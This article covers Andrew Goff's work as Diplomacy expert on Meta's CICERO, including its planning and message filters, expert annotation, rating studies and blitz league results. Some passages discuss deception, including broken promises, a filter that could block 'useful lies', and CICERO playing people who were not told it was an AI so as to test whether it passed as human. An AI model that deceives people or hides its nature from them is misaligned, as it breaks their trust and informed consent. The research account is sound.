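# Andrew Goff's role as Diplomacy expert in building and evaluating Meta's CICERO

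## Diplomacy, CICERO and Andrew Goff's place on the team

CICERO is an artificial intelligence system that plays the board game Diplomacy with people and negotiates with them in written English. Meta announced it on November 22, 2022, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explained how it works in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in the journal *Science*. Most of the 26 authors worked on the algorithms and code. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, and two other players are credited instead with "Diplomacy expertise and data annotation". A champion's possible contribution to such a project depends on what the game demands of its players and how CICERO chooses its moves and messages.

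### The game

Diplomacy starts in 1901, and each of its seven players runs one European power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centers. Each center a player controls can sustain one army or fleet, so at the end of a game year a player with more centers than units may build, and a player with fewer must disband. A player who gains 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

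Diplomacy has no dice, and all units are equally strong. On a normal turn, a player gives each unit one order. A unit can hold, move to a neighboring region or support another unit's hold or move, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. When units contest a region, the side with more support usually prevails, and if support is equal, no unit moves. An unsupported attacker therefore cannot push out an unsupported defender. Players can support their own attacks, but most begin with only three units and have several borders to watch, so the supporting unit often has to come from another player.

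That is why players hold private one-to-one conversations before the spring and fall moves. They can discuss anything they like, such as planned orders, truces, or the reliability of a third player. All seven then submit their orders at the same time, and no agreement binds them.

USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article about a later study of CICERO's messages, gives the example of Germany promising to support an English invasion of Sweden (players go by the names of their powers). Suppose that England has a fleet in Norway, Russia has one in Sweden, and Germany has one in Denmark, next to Sweden. If Germany keeps its word, England attacks with the strength of two units against one, and the Russian fleet has to leave. If the German fleet does anything else, the attack is one against one and fails. Germany could also sail into the North Sea, if England trusted the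 promise and left it empty. England can't wait to see what Germany does, because both commit their orders before either sees the other's. No rule punishes Germany for breaking its promise, but England will remember and may tell the other players.

Germany may have planned this all along, or it may have meant the promise and changed its mind after hearing from Russia. The researchers in the USC Viterbi article compared what players wrote with what they then did, which reveals a broken promise but cannot by itself distinguish these two cases. Only the first is a lie in the strict sense, meaning a message that states a plan the sender does not hold when sending it. A "stab" is an attack on a player who had reason to expect cooperation, whether or not the attacker lied first.

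Players also infer a lot from a refusal. In *The Board Game of the Alpha Nerds*, Hill (2014) describes a game at the world championship in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. About eight hours in, Hill asked the English player, an ally for several game years, to support an army in Spain. The English player refused, and Hill immediately concluded that a betrayal was coming.

Outright wins are uncommon. More often the players agree to stop or the game reaches a fixed end date, and the organizers apply a scoring system. CICERO's test games ended after the game year 1908, so a full game had sixteen rounds of negotiation. A player who reached 18 centers took all the points. Otherwise each player's share was proportional to the square of the number of centers held:

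$$\text{share}_i = \frac{n_i^2}{\sum_j n_j^2}$$

If five survivors hold 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centers, the squares total 300. The leader gets 144/300, or 48 percent, and the player with half as many centers gets only 12 percent. An ally who grows faster therefore also reduces a player's share of the score, and players tend to be more tempted to stab their allies toward the end.

### How CICERO turns a plan into a message

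The programs that beat people at chess, Go and poker relied heavily on self-play, or games against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this can in principle produce a strategy that no opponent beats on average. But in Diplomacy a player needs allies, and copies of a program can settle into habits that human allies do not share. Bakhtin and colleagues had already encountered this problem in "no-press" Diplomacy, the variant without conversation. A self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several people.

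The team's solution was to base CICERO on records of human play from the website webDiplomacy.net. The records covered 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in total. The team used them to train a model to predict what a person would do, given the board and the conversation so far.

A program that only imitates human players is gullible. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad CICERO has agreed to move out of Paris. In the human games, such messages appeared only when there had been an agreement, so a purely imitative program might leave Paris even if it never agreed to and the move is a blunder.

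So CICERO has a planner, which treats the human prediction as a starting point and then asks what would actually benefit each player. The method, called piKL, assumes that player $i$ tries to maximize

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, a probability for each possible set of orders, and $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's policies. $u_i$ is how well the player can expect to do, $\tau_i$ is the policy that imitation predicts, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the player's policy has moved away from $\tau_i$. $\lambda$ controls how strongly the calculation penalizes that movement. A high value yields predictions close to ordinary human play, while a low value yields strong but perhaps unusual moves. The planner repeats the calculation, adjusting each policy to the others, and then picks CICERO's own orders as the best reply to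 the policies it predicts. The team used a smaller $\lambda$ for choosing CICERO's orders than for predicting other players' moves, so conversation influences those predictions more than it influences CICERO's own orders.

The estimates behind $u_i$ came from self-play, in which CICERO's value model learned which positions are good. The training penalized play that differed too much from the human records. The team did not simulate conversations during this stage, which would have taken an enormous amount of computation. They relied on the fact that moves in human games already reflect the conversations that preceded them.

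The planner's choice then becomes an intent, which is a set of moves for CICERO and for the player it is addressing. CICERO's moves are the ones it currently plans to play. The recipient's are chosen from those the recipient is reasonably likely to make, based on which would help CICERO most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes messages based on the intent, the board and the earlier conversation. If CICERO is France and the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the model might write a polite request to England for that support, as in an example from Meta AI.

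The team took a language model already trained on English text from the internet and trained it further on the 40,408 Diplomacy games. Connecting words with moves required an intent label on every message in those games, and another model supplied these labels automatically. Experts labeled far smaller sets for other purposes, so "data annotation" in Goff's credit does not mean that people labeled millions of messages by hand.

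Finally, before CICERO sends a message, a series of filters rejects candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, contain toxic language, or would damage CICERO's position, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. The planner runs again each time CICERO sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn CICERO plays the most recent plan. A message can therefore match the plan when CICERO sends it but not the orders CICERO plays a few minutes later.

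CICERO reasoned about conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Strong human players think about this constantly, which is one reason to want them on the team. CICERO still ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game in an online league.

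### Goff and the other Diplomacy experts

Goff, an Australian, won the World Diplomacy Championship in Columbus in 2009, Sydney in 2011 and Washington in 2018. He came third in 2016 and second in 2019. Cyrille Sevin of France is the only other player with three world titles. When Meta launched CICERO, Goff's endorsement was labelled "3x Diplomacy World Champion", according to *human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, a forum summary of the release.

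His style is harder to document than his results. *Interview with Andrew Goff* lists the topics of Amby's podcast conversation with him about his 2018 victory. Goff played England, his least favorite power, on the final board, and he explained why he had wanted to be the first player stabbed in the west. They also discussed how to avoid becoming everyone's main target. Presumably a player who has just been attacked looks less dangerous to the rest of the table, which improves his chances of winning without requiring a false promise.

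That would fit a wider view among serious players. Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, reports that the professional scene believes elite players can win without lying to their opponents. Goff's own remarks about good play concern temperament. In a Reddit question-and-answer session that the CICERO team held on December 8, 2022, under the account name MetaAI_Official, he called revenge an understandable emotion that "doesn't help you win games of Diplomacy". He added that strong players do not get "tilted", a gaming term for letting frustration spoil one's decisions. All of this is consistent with a courteous player who deceives little, but it does not establish how often he lied at the board.

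In the same session Goff described himself as "someone who isn't an AI specialist". Asked something like who on the team had learned the most, he named himself. He wrote that he was "obviously OK at Diplomacy", but that how his colleagues approached the AI problems had astonished him. He said he soaked up ideas every day he worked with them, which suggests he was in regular contact with the researchers, though he gave no hours or dates.

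The sentence about Goff in the author contributions at the end of the *Science* paper reads: "A.G., K.K., and M.Z. provided Diplomacy expertise and data annotation." It does not specify what each of the three did. K.K. is Karthik Konath, who won the European championship in 2024. M.Z. is Markus Zijlstra, who reached the final of a major invitational tournament in 2021 and whom Goff credited on Reddit with organizing the games against people.

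It does separate them from the rest of the team:

| Contribution | Number of authors | Is Goff among them? |
|---|---:|---|
| Algorithms, code and experiments | 19 | No |
| Diplomacy expertise and data annotation | 3 | Yes |
| Data collection | 2 | No |
| Management of the research team | 2 | No |
| Writing the paper | 15 | No |

The writers all come from the algorithm and management groups, so each appears in the table twice. Goff is a full co-author, but the statement does not list him among those who designed the system or drafted the text.

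The byline lists the individual authors alphabetically after the collective name "Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team", so their order does not show who did what. Goff is seventh, between Daniel Fried and Jonathan Gray, and a citation such as "Goff et al." would wrongly suggest that he led the research. A mark in the byline identifies fourteen authors as equal contributors, and Goff, Konath and Zijlstra are not among them. All 26 have a Meta AI affiliation, but this does not show whether Goff was an employee, a contractor or something else.

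There seems to be no public account of when or how Goff joined the team. Noam Brown, a computer scientist at Meta and one of the paper's lead authors, started on the project in 2019 and expected it to take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. The team submitted the paper on September 15, 2022, while the online league was still under way. The team's earlier Diplomacy research dealt with the no-press game, which has no messages to label, so Goff probably did his annotation work in the later part of those three years, although he could have advised on strategy before then.

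## What the Diplomacy experts contributed to building CICERO

Expert players mainly influenced the messages CICERO sent. They wrote openings for the language model to copy and marked bad messages so the team could adjust its filters. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the technical supplement to the *Science* paper, describes this work in some detail but doesn't name anyone who did it.

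| Task | Material | Who did it, in the team's words |
|---|---|---|
| Writing model opening messages | Number not given | "Diplomacy experts" |
| Comparing openings with and without these models | 121 pairs | "participants" |
| Labeling messages as sensible or nonsense | 3,267 messages | Experts, also called "annotators" |
| Finding messages that contradict the intent | 1,013 messages | Experts |
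| Reviewing the filter for such contradictions | 5 self-play games | "a Diplomacy expert" |
| Comparing messages a filter accepted and rejected | 127 scenarios | "human Diplomacy experts" |
| Writing down the orders a message implies | 194 messages | "authors" |
| Deciding whether a message needs a reply | 59 situations | "annotators" |

The experts were most likely Goff, Konath and Zijlstra, the three authors credited with Diplomacy expertise. Bakhtin and colleagues state in a note to the byline that the team had no collaborators beyond the listed authors, though paid annotators might not have counted as collaborators. The only experts whom Brown and colleagues identify as authors of the paper are the two who rated messages from 126 game situations in a separate exercise.

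### Opening messages

CICERO's language model was trained on messages from webDiplomacy players of all skill levels. The team set it to write like a player in the top rating group, roughly the best 20 percent, but its messages still varied in style and quality. The problem was worst in the first message of a game, when the model had no earlier conversation to draw on. The model also tended to imitate its own previous messages, so a short, dull opening made later messages more likely to be short and dull.

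Experts wrote a set of good messages in advance. Before CICERO sent its first message of a game, the program picked two of these at random, both addressed to other players, and inserted them into the conversation history as if CICERO had already sent them. The model then continued in the same style, though the intent still determined which moves it discussed.

Brown and colleagues print two example messages, both from Austria. In one, Austria offers to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia, two regions near the German border, free of units, and adds that it likes to see Germany do well. In the other, Austria tells Turkey that an alliance between them is underrated because nobody expects it, and offers to help Turkey take Rumania or Sevastopol that year. Both messages are friendly and make a specific offer that the other player can accept or refuse, whereas an opening such as "Hi, want to work together?"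 gives the recipient much less to respond to.

The team ran a blind test in which participants compared 121 pairs of messages, one written with the experts' examples and one without, shown in random order. Participants could also choose neither. They preferred the message written with the examples in 73 percent of pairs, or about 88. It is unclear whether these participants were experts, or how many of the other 33 pairs were ties. The test also measured only which first message people preferred, not whether it was more likely to win an ally.

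### Deciding what counts as nonsense

CICERO sent about 130 messages per game, and the language model often produced candidate messages that contradicted earlier ones or referred to impossible moves. In one test game CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then objected to the move. The Italian player, one of the paper's authors, replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" CICERO's objection had got past the filters, and in a real game it could have lost CICERO an ally.

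The main defense was 16 classifiers that estimated how likely a message was to be nonsense. The team trained them without expert labels. It used software to damage millions of real messages, for example by changing "Paris" to "Picardy", or by blanking out half the words and having a weaker model fill the gaps. The classifiers learned to tell the damaged messages from the originals. Several focused on tasks the language model did badly, such as counting units or explaining the reason for a move.

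Each of the 16 classifiers gave a probability, and the team set a separate threshold for each. The filter rejected a message if any classifier's probability exceeded its threshold. To choose the thresholds, the team relied on the experts to identify which messages really were nonsense.

The experts labeled messages from 11 games that CICERO played against people during development. The team used 1,448 of these messages to tune the thresholds and kept 362 for evaluation. Of the tuning messages, 348 were nonsense and 1,100 were sensible. The team tried out random combinations of thresholds and settled on one with a recall of 90.2 percent, meaning that the filter caught 90.2 percent of the truly bad messages. It flagged 63.19 percent of all messages. Brown and colleagues report these percentages and the numbers of nonsense and sensible messages, from which one can calculate the rest:

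| Experts' label | Rejected by the filter | Accepted by the filter | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonsense | 314 | 34 | 348 |
| Sensible | 601 | 499 | 1,100 |
| Total | 915 | 533 | 1,448 |

The filter thus discarded almost two sensible messages for every bad one it caught. That would be a terrible result for a spam filter, but CICERO could simply write another message. If 36.81 percent of candidates pass, the expected number of attempts is

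$$\frac{1}{1-0.6319} \approx 2.72$$

In exchange, the share of nonsense fell from 24 percent of the candidates to about 6 percent of the accepted messages.

A very strict filter might have left CICERO with only bland replies such as "ok", which rarely contain mistakes but would make it a less appealing ally. The team therefore checked how the filter affected message length. The median length fell by 7.3 percent overall, but by only 1.7 percent among messages of at least 30 characters, so the filter had little effect on the longer messages in which players plan their moves.

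The other 362 messages are a fairer test because the team had chosen the thresholds to suit the tuning messages. On those 362, the filter caught about 80 of the 96 nonsense messages, or 83 percent, according to Bakhtin and colleagues. Later, before the final version of CICERO entered the blitz league, an online league with five-minute negotiation turns, experts labeled another 1,457 messages from 10 games there. Of these, 214, or 15 percent, were nonsense, compared with 25 percent in the development games. This may help explain why the filter rejected 53 percent of candidates in CICERO's official league games rather than 63 percent, although the opponents and the version of the system had also changed.

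The team also tried comparing CICERO's scores with and without its nonsense filters in games between programs, but the results were misleading. Against six programs that imitated human play, CICERO averaged 32.0 percent of the score with the filters and 35.8 percent without them. Removing the filters let CICERO send more messages, and the imitation programs became friendlier to anyone who wrote to them a lot, almost regardless of the messages' content. In the human records, frequent friendly messages tend to accompany real friendship, and the programs had learned this correlation.

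A human ally would notice nonsense in CICERO's messages, so the team needed readers who knew the game. This is probably the best argument that the experts' labels mattered, but it is harder to say how much, because the team reported no games against people with the filters switched off.

### Contradictions and leaks

A message can make sense and still contradict CICERO's plan. Suppose CICERO intends to attack Munich, but the language model generates a message saying that its army will stay where it is. To catch such messages, a second filter used a model that predicts moves from the conversation. The filter rejected a message if adding it to the conversation lowered the predicted probability of CICERO's intended orders by more than 0.005.

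Experts had found 20 contradictions among 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO played against people. With the chosen threshold, the filter caught 13 of the 20 (65 percent) and also rejected 24 percent of the other messages, or about 240. Catching one more or one fewer contradiction would have changed that 65 percent rate by five percentage points, so it is only a rough estimate.

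One Diplomacy expert also read messages from five self-play games, and Brown and colleagues quote this review. The expert found that most of the rejected messages did not clearly contradict the plan, but that many were poor for other reasons. The expert described what the filter removed as "either bad [dialogue] or generic waffle" and judged the remaining conversation better. The expert found no case where the filter had blocked a useful lie, meaning a message that contradicted the plan but would have helped CICERO. "Waffle" in this sense is British and Australian usage, and Goff is Australian, but that is far too little evidence to identify the reviewer.

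A third filter dealt with the opposite problem, messages that matched CICERO's plan so closely that they revealed it. The language model based its messages on the moves CICERO intended to play, so it could tell a victim exactly where an attack was coming. Alexander Miller, who managed the research team, explained this in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023). In his example, a CICERO unit stands next to two enemy centers, and the enemy has one unit that can defend either.

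On the Diplomacy map, this could be a Russian army in Silesia, which borders both Berlin and Munich, facing a German army in Kiel. If both German centers are empty, Germany has to guess which one Russia will attack. If Germany moves to that center, neither army gets in. Otherwise Russia takes a center, and its chance of doing so is about one half. If CICERO is playing Russia and mentions to Germany that it is going to Munich, that chance falls to nearly zero.

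The filter estimated this cost before CICERO sent anything. For each candidate message $m$, the planner predicted how the recipient would play after reading it, and then calculated the expected score of CICERO's intended orders:

$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}_{a_j \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid m)}\left[u_i(a_i^{*}, a_j)\right]$$

Here $a_i^{*}$ is what CICERO intends to play, $\pi_j(\cdot \mid m)$ is the recipient's predicted policy after the message, and $u_i$ is CICERO's expected score. CICERO's orders stay fixed because the calculation measures what happens if the recipient learns something from the message and CICERO still plays those orders.

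The program generated eight candidate messages. It dropped the three with the lowest values and picked at random from the other five only if the best and worst values differed by at least 0.007 points, on a scale where an average player scores about 0.143, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The team set these limits so that the filter would act about 15 percent of the time. They chose not to have the program pick the message with the highest value. Miller said that the estimates weren't good enough for that, though they could be used to detect messages that were "strategically catastrophic".

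Diplomacy experts then compared accepted messages with rejected ones in 127 scenarios, according to Bakhtin and colleagues. Where they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62 percent of the time. When they preferred the rejected message, they may have been considering things that the calculation left out, such as whether a blunt but open message would build trust for later turns. Expert players also picked specific situations in which to try the filter, but the team did not publish the results.

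The remaining annotation jobs were smaller. An unnamed annotator, who is not described as an expert, marked messages from self-play games that referred to things CICERO could not know about. The team used these messages to compile a list of about 100 blocked words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game". Miller recalled the sort of message they wanted to stop. When a player asked CICERO where it had been, it answered that it had been on a call with its girlfriend.

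Meta's team used the 59 reply situations in the first table to adjust the model that decided when CICERO should write to someone. They used the 194 messages with handwritten orders to test the automatic intent labels. For the message "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", the label had to include that move. The first version of the labeling model labeled 77 percent of the messages correctly, and the final version labeled 97 percent correctly. Any of the 26 authors could have written these test answers, so they are weaker evidence of Goff's contribution than the work credited to experts.

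### Strategy and the view "under the hood"

No such record exists for advice on strategy. Brown and colleagues describe no step at which an expert rated positions or recommended moves. CICERO drew its possible orders from a model that imitated human players and a model trained in self-play. It kept 35 sets of orders for each player, and the planner compared them using values learned from self-play. The openings came from the human records. On the first turn, the team made the penalty for departing from human habits ten times as large so that CICERO would play the range of openings that people normally play.

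Self-play made CICERO considerably stronger. When the team replaced the self-play values with values learned only from human games, CICERO's score against the six imitation programs fell from 32.0 to 25.8 percent. Goff's three world titles are therefore not evidence that CICERO played his strategy.

Experts could still have influenced the planner in conversation. For example, the team relaxed its assumptions about how carefully people choose between moves when a position is volatile. Brown and colleagues attribute this change to an "informal observation" about human players but don't say who made it. Goff would have been an obvious person to ask, but some of the researchers had also learned the game seriously. Miller had never heard of Diplomacy before the project began, but he later competed at the North American and world championships, where he says he did not place highly.

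Besides consulting its advisers, the team drew on the records of strong players. The top 5 percent of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. A system that copied the average would have missed chances to coordinate, so the team added rules that made CICERO write more often. In the first two game years, it tried to contact every player at the start of each turn. Later it tried to contact anyone with whom it planned to exchange support or attack a common enemy. The team justified the change with the data, though a champion might well have recommended it too.

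Experts probably also played against CICERO. In the December 2022 Reddit session, a league player called Specialist-Regret241 said that "some of the players who were involved in the playtesting and design side" were "pretty good". The player named no one, but the comment suggests that strong players did more than label messages.

Goff praised the researchers and also wrote in the same session, as MetaAI_Official, that it was fascinating to see "under the hood" and watch how the model responded to what human players wrote. He connected this with detecting other people's lies. He could evidently see some of CICERO's internal predictions, which an ordinary opponent could not, as well as its finished messages.

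Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of what Goff might have seen. CICERO, playing France, offers to end a long fight with England. If England agrees and asks only that the French fleet withdraw, CICERO predicts with 85 percent probability that England will leave the Channel, and withdraws its fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an English attack with about 90 percent probability and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but also wants France to vacate Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving both centers would make it too vulnerable. An experienced player can judge from these predictions whether CICERO has interpreted the offer correctly before it moves a unit.

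The CICERO team originally planned for games with 24-hour turns but switched to five-minute turns. Emily Dinan, one of the lead authors, explained on Reddit that a single game with 24-hour turns could take months. Goff added that longer games would need "anti-weirdness" steps, because an AI that answered within five minutes at any hour of the day "would not feel right at all". He thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense, because players would need longer and more complex messages while still exchanging quick tactical ones.

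The team also had to decide how to handle the chat after a game, when players usually talk over what happened. Goff, again writing as MetaAI_Official, said they had discussed this several times. They could have had a person write CICERO's side of the chat, but every solution felt like "faking it", and they chose the most honest approach they could. His use of "we" suggests he took part in these discussions. Even so, the other players did not yet know that one of their opponents was an AI.

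## How expert ratings and live games tested CICERO

Two expert players rated messages from CICERO's language model, Goff himself played against the system, and 82 people played against it in an online league without knowing that one of their opponents was a program. The ratings measure how good the messages looked to the experts before any player had to act on them. Goff is one of the world's best players, but his games against CICERO were informal. Only the league produced scores from a large number of games, and its players varied a lot in skill.

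### Rating messages in 126 situations

To test whether receiving the board state and planned moves improved the language model's messages, Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of it. The plain language model received only the earlier conversation. Another version also received the game state, such as unit positions and recent orders. The full model, which CICERO used, received the planned moves, or "intent", as well.

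Two expert Diplomacy players read messages that these models wrote in 126 game situations. They judged whether each message was consistent with the state of the game, whether it was consistent with CICERO's plan, and whether it was notably good compared with what an average person would write.

| Model | Consistent with the state | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model alone | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
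| With game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| With game state and intent (CICERO) | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

The plain model's messages agreed with the plan 76 percent of the time, even though the model had not seen it. A vague or friendly message contradicts hardly any plan, and a model trained on human games will often predict the obvious move. The ratings cover messages before filtering, so the ones CICERO sent were probably somewhat better.

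In counts, the three models wrote 26, 37 and 47 high-quality messages out of 126. Adding the intent therefore gained only ten. If the two sets of messages were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.294 \times 0.706}{126} + \frac{0.373 \times 0.627}{126}} \approx 0.059$$

The gain is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 11.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

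That calculation is rough, because both models wrote messages for the same situations. A proper test would depend on how often the verdict changed from one model to the other, which the published totals don't show. The totals would be the same if the intent turned ten ordinary messages into good ones and spoiled none, or if it improved 30 and spoiled 20. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation in the first case, but in the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

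The evidence for the game state and the intent together is stronger, since the rise from 26 to 47 is about three standard errors by the same rough method. As one would expect, the intent had its clearest effect on consistency with the plan, where the number of messages that failed fell from 21 to 9.

Bakhtin and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text in real human messages. It fell from 8.02 to 7.94 when the model was given the game state and to 7.70 with the intent. These numbers don't depend on raters' judgment, but the intent labels came from a model that had already read the messages, so they carried hints about the text that almost guaranteed some improvement.

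Bakhtin and colleagues disclose that both raters co-wrote the paper, which gave them a stake in the result. The raters knew that a machine had written the messages, but not which model had written each one. This was an important but imperfect safeguard, since a message about an impossible move suggests that the model had no access to the board.

The raters had also picked the situations they found interesting from human games that the team had set aside for testing, so the percentages don't describe an ordinary turn of Diplomacy. This affects the comparison between models less, because all three faced the same situations. A more serious problem is that the team published no ratings of human messages, even though people had written messages in those games. Without such ratings, readers can't tell whether 37 percent is better or worse than a typical player would manage.

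The team also did not publish how often the two raters agreed. All nine percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of messages out of 126. If both raters had judged every message separately and the team had averaged their verdicts, some of those numbers would very likely have ended in a half. Each message probably got a single verdict, either because the raters divided the work or because they settled it together. Bakhtin and colleagues released the data behind their figures and tables on Zenodo, a public research archive, as one 52.7-megabyte file. The description there doesn't include the raters' names or an agreement rate, so anyone looking for the rate would have to check the file for each rater's labels.

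Goff may have been one of the two experts who did the ratings, but the paper doesn't establish this. It credits three authors for Diplomacy expertise, and the team might also have counted one of its stronger researcher-players as an expert.

### Goff's games against CICERO

Wired reported in October 2023 that Goff "probably had a winning record" against CICERO. One of his losses came when CICERO guided a beginner against him.

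The word "probably" suggests that nobody kept a formal tally. A winning record is also hard to define in a seven-player game, where a player can finish ahead of CICERO without winning and the other five players affect both results. The beginner's victory is more striking, because a novice would rarely outplay a three-time world champion unaided. But it was only one game, and even the best player in a Diplomacy game often loses.

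These were most likely internal test or demonstration games. CICERO certainly played some such games against its makers. Bakhtin and colleagues print conversations from test games with unnamed authors. In one, CICERO, playing France, refuses to give up Tunis to Turkey and proposes Serbia and Rome instead. The human player objects that these are "impossible targets", but is persuaded after CICERO describes a route by sea.

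On its gameplay page, Meta AI says visitors can watch CICERO "play with experts" in a series of videos. In several of them, "Andrew" discusses CICERO's play with "Adam" or "Noam", presumably Goff with his co-authors Adam Lerer and Noam Brown. The captions show that Adam played alongside CICERO, which suggested a better move to him in one game, but they don't show that Andrew played alongside it. A game in which CICERO coaches a beginner would not match the league's format, because there CICERO played a power of its own and the organizers kept its identity secret.

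*Human-Level Performance in No-Press* (2020), which shares four authors with the *Science* paper on CICERO, reports a more formal test of this kind, in which an expert could not exploit the team's no-press agent even in repeated play. That is a demanding standard, because someone who plays the same program repeatedly can look for its habits. The *Science* paper reports no such experiment for CICERO, and Goff's informal record is the nearest thing to one.

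### Results in the blitz league

CICERO played 40 league games between August 19 and October 13, 2022, sending 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Its mean score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. The opponents' average follows from CICERO's because the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100 percent. An equal share would be 14.3 percent, so CICERO scored about 1.8 times that.

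Bakhtin and colleagues list every participant's average score. CICERO ranked tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. It ranked fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, which is the "top 10 percent" cited in Meta's announcement. It ranked second among the 19 who played at least five, behind a player who averaged 35.05 percent over 11 games.

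Although 37 of the 82 people played CICERO just once, it was also far ahead of the regular players as a group. The 18 people with at least five games filled 129 of the 240 human seats and averaged about 14.4 percent, while everyone else averaged about 10 percent. The ranking slightly favors CICERO because the list covers only games that included it, so every human had it as an opponent and it never faced itself.

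CICERO also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. Each of the 21 participants could play up to six games, and their best three counted. This rule favors people who play often, since they can discard more bad results. Only six participants played five games or more.

The scores alone can't show how much CICERO owed to its conversation and how much to its tactics. Entering a silent version, or one whose messages ignored its plan, would have helped test this. Emily Dinan, writing as MetaAI_Official, explained that the team had not tried either with people because they expected such a program to frustrate the other players and be quickly recognized as an AI.

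CICERO's orders offer some indirect evidence that talking helped it coordinate. It averaged 2.6 coordinated moves per game, in which one player supported another's move and the second player made that move. The orders it would have chosen at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, would have produced 2.075. The human players in the same games averaged 3.514. CICERO outscored them while coordinating less, which suggests that tactical strength accounted for a good part of its results.

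### Five-minute turns

Switching from 24-hour to five-minute turns let players finish a game within two hours, but it also made the test easier for CICERO in one respect. Dinan said that people write much longer messages in the slow format and have time to question a bot about its mistakes, which can lead it to make more. Bakhtin and colleagues also suspect that players did not remark on CICERO's errors partly because they had little time and partly because people sometimes make similar errors.

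The team gave each of CICERO's six conversations a separate machine so that it could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. They had trained a model to predict how long a person would wait before writing, but the records of human games didn't show when turns began or ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it. In the league, CICERO instead waited 15 seconds, or longer if it needed more time to compute a reply.

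Goff's remark about "anti-weirdness" steps concerned longer games, a format CICERO did not enter, so it is not evidence that he designed CICERO's reply times in the league.

### How strong was the field?

Reddit user edwardzachary785 asked the team how they had found players and checked that the field had a mix of skill levels. Specialist-Regret241, who claimed to be a poor player but to have beaten CICERO in two games out of three, answered first. They reported seeing a wide range of skill, but nobody whom Diplomacy players would place at the top of the game, and called the format "very new" and "very niche". They rated the players from the "playtesting and design side" more highly. Those players could have been people who had tested CICERO or people who had designed the league. If they had tested CICERO, some of its opponents were connected to the project.

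Alexander Miller replied for Meta that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and that it included both beginners and people with good results in other tournaments. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can do well in online tournaments without being among the best in the world. Neither account mentions a champion in the league. The results are good evidence that CICERO was much better than the average participant at fast Diplomacy, but little evidence of how it would have done at a table of players like Goff.

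In this exchange, Goff praised Markus Zijlstra, his fellow expert on the team, as "instrumental" in organizing the event and "deeply connected" to the online community. Zijlstra had persuaded people to play many games and had made sure there was "a good balance", and Goff had heard from participants that they enjoyed it. The phrase "data annotation" doesn't suggest this kind of expert work, but a league needs people who turn up week after week for two-hour games. Because Zijlstra, one of CICERO's authors, helped recruit its opponents, the league was not an independent test, though nothing indicates that he chose weak players.

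### What the players knew

The website webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. It did not tell the league's participants that CICERO was in their games. Players also could not see one another's usernames during a game.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for this secrecy. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected players who knew about a bot to try to find it and then favor it or gang up on it. Several players in their earlier no-press experiments had already said they tried to identify the program in order to attack it.

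No message during the 40 games suggested that a player believed an opponent was an AI. One person voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game, but the suspicion did not spread. This is a weaker result than passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. The league players had seven powers to think about and little reason to suspect that one was played by an AI. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that the team knew CICERO was not ready for a test that involved interrogation.

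When Goff explained why the team had not wanted a person to write CICERO's messages in the chat after a game, he added that honesty toward the community was "an ethical consideration that underpinned the whole project". This makes sense for the chat, where a human ghostwriter would have added another deception for no scientific purpose. It is harder to apply to the games themselves, since the experiment depended on people not knowing whom they were playing.

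Popular Science reported that players learned they had played with an AI after the game ended. According to the *Science* paper, the team informed all participants at the end of the research. The paper's account is more reliable, since telling players after each game would have spoiled the rest of the season. The team also gave participants ways to contact the authors and asked permission to publish their conversations with CICERO, but no one had been able to refuse to play with it.

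### Later tests of playing strength

Other researchers later tested CICERO with human players in two dozen games, which involved more than 200 hours of human play in total. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), their paper on the games, is mainly about communication but also finds that CICERO could consistently outplay people.

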